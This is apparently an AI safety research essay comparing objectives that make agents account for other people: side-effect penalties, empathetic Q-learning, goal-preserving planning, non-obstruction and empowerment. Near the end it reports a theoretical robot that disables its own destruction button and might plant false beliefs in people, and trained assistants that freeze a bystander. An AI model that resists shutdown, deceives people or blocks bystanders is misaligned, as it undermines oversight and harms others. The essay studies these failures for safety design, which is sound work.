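In October 2024, Turner wrote fondly of the work but said its suggested uses now "seem quaint". Between 2018 and 2021, he had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and from agents that learned by competing in simulated games. Instead, AI systems had learned language and general concepts.

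This form of penalty is still in use, although these expectations have not lasted. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* penalizes an agent for departing from a cautious default action, but it measures the departure using scores from separate overseers instead of the agent's own abilities.

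## What each approach must know about other agents

In the Peanut kitchen, the agent with the other-regarding term disinfected because it knew the next cook had an allergy. A robot in a real kitchen would usually have to guess. The Krakovna-style agent needed no information about the next cook's body, but it left the cook unable to make a meal. So the choice between the two terms depends partly on how much a designer can find out about the other agents, and on what the agent does when that information is wrong.

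| Information | Self-regarding term | Other-regarding term |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | What the acting agent can do from each state | What the others can do from each state |
| Wants | A probability for each future task, possibly the same for all | Possible value functions of the others, with a probability for each |
| Other people's behaviour | Only for predicting the reference state | Already part of their value functions |
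| Default action | For the version with a baseline | None, since the losses-only version uses the initial state |
| Weights | One for all future tasks | One for each agent, or one for everybody and a common scale |

An agent can learn its own abilities by trying to reach various goals and recording how long each takes, but it can't learn other people's abilities this way. Alamdari and colleagues mostly obtained the other agents' value functions by training those agents first, which nobody can do with students. In the sequential setting, the acting agent stops before the others begin. A robot that leaves traces of peanut never sees the next cook fail, so it can't correct a wrong belief about her unless somebody tells it what happened.

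Even the term that preserves the robot's own future options requires some knowledge of other people if it has a baseline. If the robot does not foresee that a student will drink the milk, its baseline still contains the milk, so it has a reason to guard the carton.

### When the information is wrong

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disinfecting costs the robot one extra step, worth 1, and spares an allergic successor a loss of 100. Both caring coefficients are 1, and the robot puts the probability of an allergy at $p$. Disinfecting then changes its expected reward by

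$$100\,p - 1$$

At 2%, the robot pays 1 to save 2 on average, so it disinfects. At 0.5%, it would save only 0.5, so it doesn't.

More generally, for a probability $p$, a loss $L$, a weight $\alpha_2$ and a cost $c$, the robot disinfects if $\alpha_2\, p\, L > c$. Only the product of $p$ and $L$ matters, so underestimating the loss tenfold has the same effect as underestimating the probability tenfold.

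Underestimating the probability of a sensitivity can do more harm than overestimating it. If the robot assumes 0.5% and the real probability is 50%, it saves itself one step, but the next cook loses 50 on average. If it assumes 50% and the real probability is 0.5%, it takes one step to prevent an average loss of 0.5. This is a reason to round such probabilities up, but only for a few risks. With 200 possible sensitivities, each with a real probability of 0.5% and each requiring its own step, a robot that assumed 2% for each would take 200 steps to prevent a total average loss of 100.

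The worst-case version ignores the probabilities, so a single possible allergy makes the robot disinfect at any probability above zero. But this version isn't always cautious. With 200 sensitivities, the minimum stays low until the robot has dealt with all of them. All 200 steps together raise it by 100, so at equal weights the robot takes none of them.

An agent with only the self-regarding term acts the same way whether the probability of an allergy is 0%, 2% or 100%, so it cannot benefit from accurate information about the next cook or be misled by false information. Alamdari and colleagues' method relies on these probabilities, and they acknowledge that if the probabilities are inaccurate, the agent may fail to accommodate others or may even harm them.

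### Comparing one person's return with another's

The calculation above measured the robot's step and the cook's loss on the same scale, but nobody can infer such a scale from behaviour. If we multiply all of a student's rewards by ten, her best actions stay the same, and so does her behaviour. A robot that watches her may learn which outcomes she prefers and which risks she accepts, but not whether a reward of 10 for her equals a reward of 10 or 100 for somebody else.

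Alamdari and colleagues list this among their method's limitations and call it a classic philosophical problem. They suggest that designers might use the caring coefficients to put everyone's values on a similar scale, but add that suitable coefficients may be hard to determine. Rescaling each person's returns so that the best final state is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0 would hide differences in how much people have at stake. If one student has to wait one step for a disinfected worktop to dry, and another cannot cook unless the robot disinfects it, both would have exactly 1 at stake after rescaling.

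The expected-return version requires the designer to compare only changes in different people's returns. The worst-case version also requires comparing the levels of those returns to determine who is worse off overall. In the corridor with the shared trolley, suppose the designer starts counting Chloe's steps earlier than Ana's and Ben's, so all her returns are 10 lower. The robot still leaves the trolley near Ana and Ben under the expected-return version. Under the worst-case version, it leaves the trolley near Chloe, because she now appears worst off wherever the trolley stands.

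The voting methods that Alamdari and colleagues suggested in 2024 could avoid some of these comparisons, since many of them use only each person's ranking of the outcomes. But a ranking doesn't show how much each person would lose. For example, nine students who would rather not wait for the worktop to dry would outvote one who cannot cook otherwise.

### Imagining oneself in the other agent's place

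Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, introduced Empathetic Q-learning, the place-swapping method mentioned earlier. The acting agent learns as follows:

1. It learns the values $Q(s,a)$ of its own actions in the usual way.
2. After each action, it constructs an imaginary state in which it and the other agent have swapped places.
3. It looks up the highest value that it could expect there, and uses this as an estimate of the other agent's prospects.
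4. It learns a second set of values from a weighted average of its own prospects and the other agent's, and chooses its actions by these.

If $y$ is the usual learning target for the agent's own values and $s'_{\text{swap}}$ is the state with the places swapped, the target for the second set is

$$y_{\text{emp}} = \sigma\, y + (1-\sigma)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_{\text{swap}}, a')$$

The weight $\sigma$ sets how selfish the acting agent is. When $\sigma$ is 1, the acting agent ignores the other agent. The designer needs no separate scale for the other agent, because the acting agent measures both agents' prospects in its own rewards.

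In one experiment, a robot shared a gridworld with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned a reward of 1 for every step it survived, up to 500. When the two collided, the one that had been above or to the right harmed the other. Harm to the robot ended its run, while harm to the cat removed it from the grid. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer, since the cat was their only source of danger. Less selfish robots learned more slowly, but they eventually survived without harming the cat.

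In a second gridworld, a robot and a human who moved at random could collect nine batteries. Each agent's first battery was worth 1, its second 0.9, and so on. A robot that took all nine would earn 5.4, while a split of five and four would earn the two a total of 7.4. Bussmann and colleagues found the most equal division at $\sigma = 0.5$. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

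These tests had only one other agent, and the programmers supplied the swapped states, even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view. The estimate also fails where the two agents want different things. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat would not. One variant they suggest counts only negative rewards. This should reduce such errors where different kinds of agents have more dislikes in common, such as physical injury, than likes.

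### Protecting a list of goals and plans

In 2022, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, replaced the value functions with a list of goals that other agents might have. They work in classical planning, where a state is a set of facts that are true or false and each action changes some of them in a known way. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have reached a goal before the plan but cannot reach it afterwards. For a list $H$ of goals $g$ and the agents $i$ who might pursue them, the planner looks for a plan that achieves its own goal and minimises

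$$\sum_{(g,i)\in H} w(g,i)\; \mathbb{1}\left[\,i \text{ can no longer reach } g\,\right]$$

The weight $w(g,i)$ can be the probability that agent $i$ acts next and has goal $g$. The best plan then maximises the chance that the next agent can still reach its goal. A stricter version protects particular plans, so that other agents do not have to find new ones.

To find out which of the other agents' goals remain possible, the planner reaches its own goal and copies the resulting state. It then checks whether each agent can reach that agent's goal from there using that agent's own actions, resetting the state to the copy before each new check. Each goal the planner gives up adds a penalty.

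In Klassen and colleagues' main example, a truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals cannot enter oily squares. The truck can clean three squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. With ordinary planning, the truck blocked all three goals and changed 17 facts. A planner that minimised changes to facts changed only 13 but still blocked all three goals. When the planner was given the animals' goals, it blocked only one. Knowing the goals helped here because the truck could choose which squares to clean.

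Planning time rose from 0.5 to 38 seconds, although part of the increase may come from using a different planning program. The measure also ignores delays, since each goal counts only as reachable or unreachable.

Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent may disrupt goals missing from the list to protect those on it. If the list contained only the beaver's goals, the truck would have no reason to clean the raccoon's path. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise acknowledge that they wrote the goals in their examples by hand. They propose learning such goals from data and compiling general knowledge of human preferences and social norms.

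### Comparing with a world without the agent

Turner has proposed a standard called non-obstruction, which also starts from a set of goals that people might have. For every goal $g$ in the set, people should be able to do at least as well with the AI system switched on as with it switched off:

$$V_g(\text{on}) \ge V_g(\text{off})$$

Here $V_g$ is how well people would achieve $g$ if they pursued it. This resembles the do-nothing baseline but uses people's abilities instead of the agent's. It requires no common scale, because it compares each goal only with itself.

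Applied to each person separately, the standard rules out both the traces of peanut and the fence around Alice's garden. Without the robot, the allergic cook could have cooked and Bob could have taken the shorter path. Under this standard, no gain to Alice from the fence makes up for Bob's longer walk. The standard is also very strict, since a robot that used a little of the shared milk might fail it.

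The comparison is also hard to define. One reader objected that if the AI system had stayed off, people might have rebooted it or switched on another one like it, so the two worlds would hardly differ. Turner replied that we should interpret the comparison reasonably, as what people could achieve by their own power within, say, a month. That interpretation is useful for thinking about a design, but a program would need a more exact rule.

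### Giving people control without knowing their goals

A designer who knows what people can do but not what they want can use a measure called empowerment. In its original form, empowerment is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the resulting state. Someone who can bring about any one of $k$ outcomes with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of empowerment, so four outcomes give 2 bits.

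In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed rewarding an assistant based on an estimate of a human's empowerment. Alamdari and colleagues say this sometimes worked better than trying to infer the human's goal, but they object that irrelevant features can affect the measure. For example, a lamp with 16 brightness settings would add 4 bits, as many as a choice of 16 meals.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* instead measures how well people could achieve many possible goals. For each goal, the AI system calculates $C_g$, the discounted probability that the person will reach it. This is close to the value of a future task in the method of Krakovna and colleagues, except that the person performs the task, with human abilities and human mistakes. A person's power in bits is

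$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

where 2 is the suggested exponent. Squaring gives two reliable choices more weight than two coin tosses.

Since $C_g$ always lies between 0 and 1, nobody can dominate the total by having enormous rewards. This makes people comparable, but it leaves out how much a goal matters to somebody. Being able to eat safely counts no more than being able to move a spice jar, unless more of the listed goals depend on it.

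The AI system then combines the power $I_h$ of each person $h$ into

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The positive parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. If $\xi = 1$ and everyone chooses with certainty, each person adds $1/n$ to the sum, where $n$ is the number of goals that person can choose from. Two people with four choices each give $1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5$. If one has eight and the other two, the sum is $0.625$, so $P$ is lower, although they have 4 bits of power between them in both cases. At $\xi = 3$, no gain for seven people with two choices each could make up for reducing an eighth person's choices from two to one.

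The AI system also needs a model of how people behave for each goal they might have, and errors in this model matter too. For example, the system might choose how many options to offer a person who wants one of them. With $k$ options, the person picks the one they want with probability $e^{b}/(e^{b}+k-1)$, where a higher $b$ means fewer mistakes. If the power measure uses the exponent 2, the person has the most power with about $e^{b}-1$ options. For a person with $b = 2$, this is about six options, which give 1.09 bits of power. If the system wrongly assumes $b = 3$, it will offer 19 options, and the person's power will fall to 0.69 bits.

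*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* contains theory and small worked examples but no experiments, and some of the predicted behaviour is worrying. In a model with one human, the robot usually allows the human to pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive the human of its help. The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped people achieve their goals.

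*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) reports a gridworld experiment with a similar objective and calls for tests with real people. To make people less dependent on the AI system, it suggests having the system assume a small probability that it will start acting at random or even minimising human power.

### When helping one person disempowers another

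In the Disempower-Grid experiments of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, the assistant moves boxes in five-by-five grids and can clear the user's way or block the bystander's. Empowerment here measures how much an agent's action reveals about where it will be three steps later. If every action leads to the same square, the agent has no empowerment.

They trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table breaks down how often the bystander lost empowerment compared with an assistant acting at random, over 100 layouts for each kind of assistant:

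| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly in all but the first two rows. The experimenters suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant had less reason to do this because it calculated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander would move at random. More information about the user's wishes therefore does not necessarily make an assistant safer for other people.

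These percentages depend on which reference assistant the trained one is compared with. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box that the trained assistant never moved. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random leaves the bystander better off, presumably by sometimes moving the box. It would not have counted if the reference were an assistant that did nothing.

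The experimenters also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weights, in 110 other layouts. The assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell. This method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

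### Using both terms together

A designer who knows some of the other agents but not all of them could use an other-regarding term for those they know and a self-regarding term as a fallback for the rest. In a deterministic world without discounting, the agent's reward for finishing in state $s'$ would be

$$r_1 + \alpha \sum_V P(V)\,V(s') + \beta \sum_i F(i)\, \min\left(V_i^*(s'),\, V_i^*(s'_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

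where $s'_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference state. The minimum matters because, without it, the fallback would give the agent a reason to carry the doll to its own door.

No one seems to have published a test of this design as a fallback for unknown agents. The closest work is a pair of suggestions by Bussmann and colleagues, who expect their method to complement measures that limit an agent's impact and think it could supply a first guess when the agent meets a new kind of agent, until it learns that agent's real rewards. The experiments with a person trapped in a vat combined a side-effect penalty with a term for that person, but the agent always knew the person was there.

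With the self-regarding term, the agent in effect assumes that an unknown person has the same abilities as itself, so the robot still would not disinfect the kitchen for a stranger. General information about people can be a better substitute for knowing the individual. If 2% of students have a severe allergy, the robot in the earlier calculation disinfects without knowing who will come next. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* expects that statistical data could supply most of what an AI system needs to know about possible human goals, without data about each individual. The agent would then use its own abilities as a stand-in only where these statistics are missing.

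The two terms can also conflict. Suppose breaking a vat lowers the fallback term by 5 after weighting, and freeing a person inside is worth 10 to her, with $\alpha = 1$. The agent breaks the vat only if it thinks someone is inside with probability above 1/2. At 40%, it leaves the vat whole, although breaking it would be worth 4 to her on average. Lowering $\beta$ whenever the agent is confident about the others would avoid some of these failures. But an agent that is confident and wrong would then lose the fallback when people need it, so the designer may have to keep $\beta$ above some minimum and accept that the agent will sometimes fail to help.
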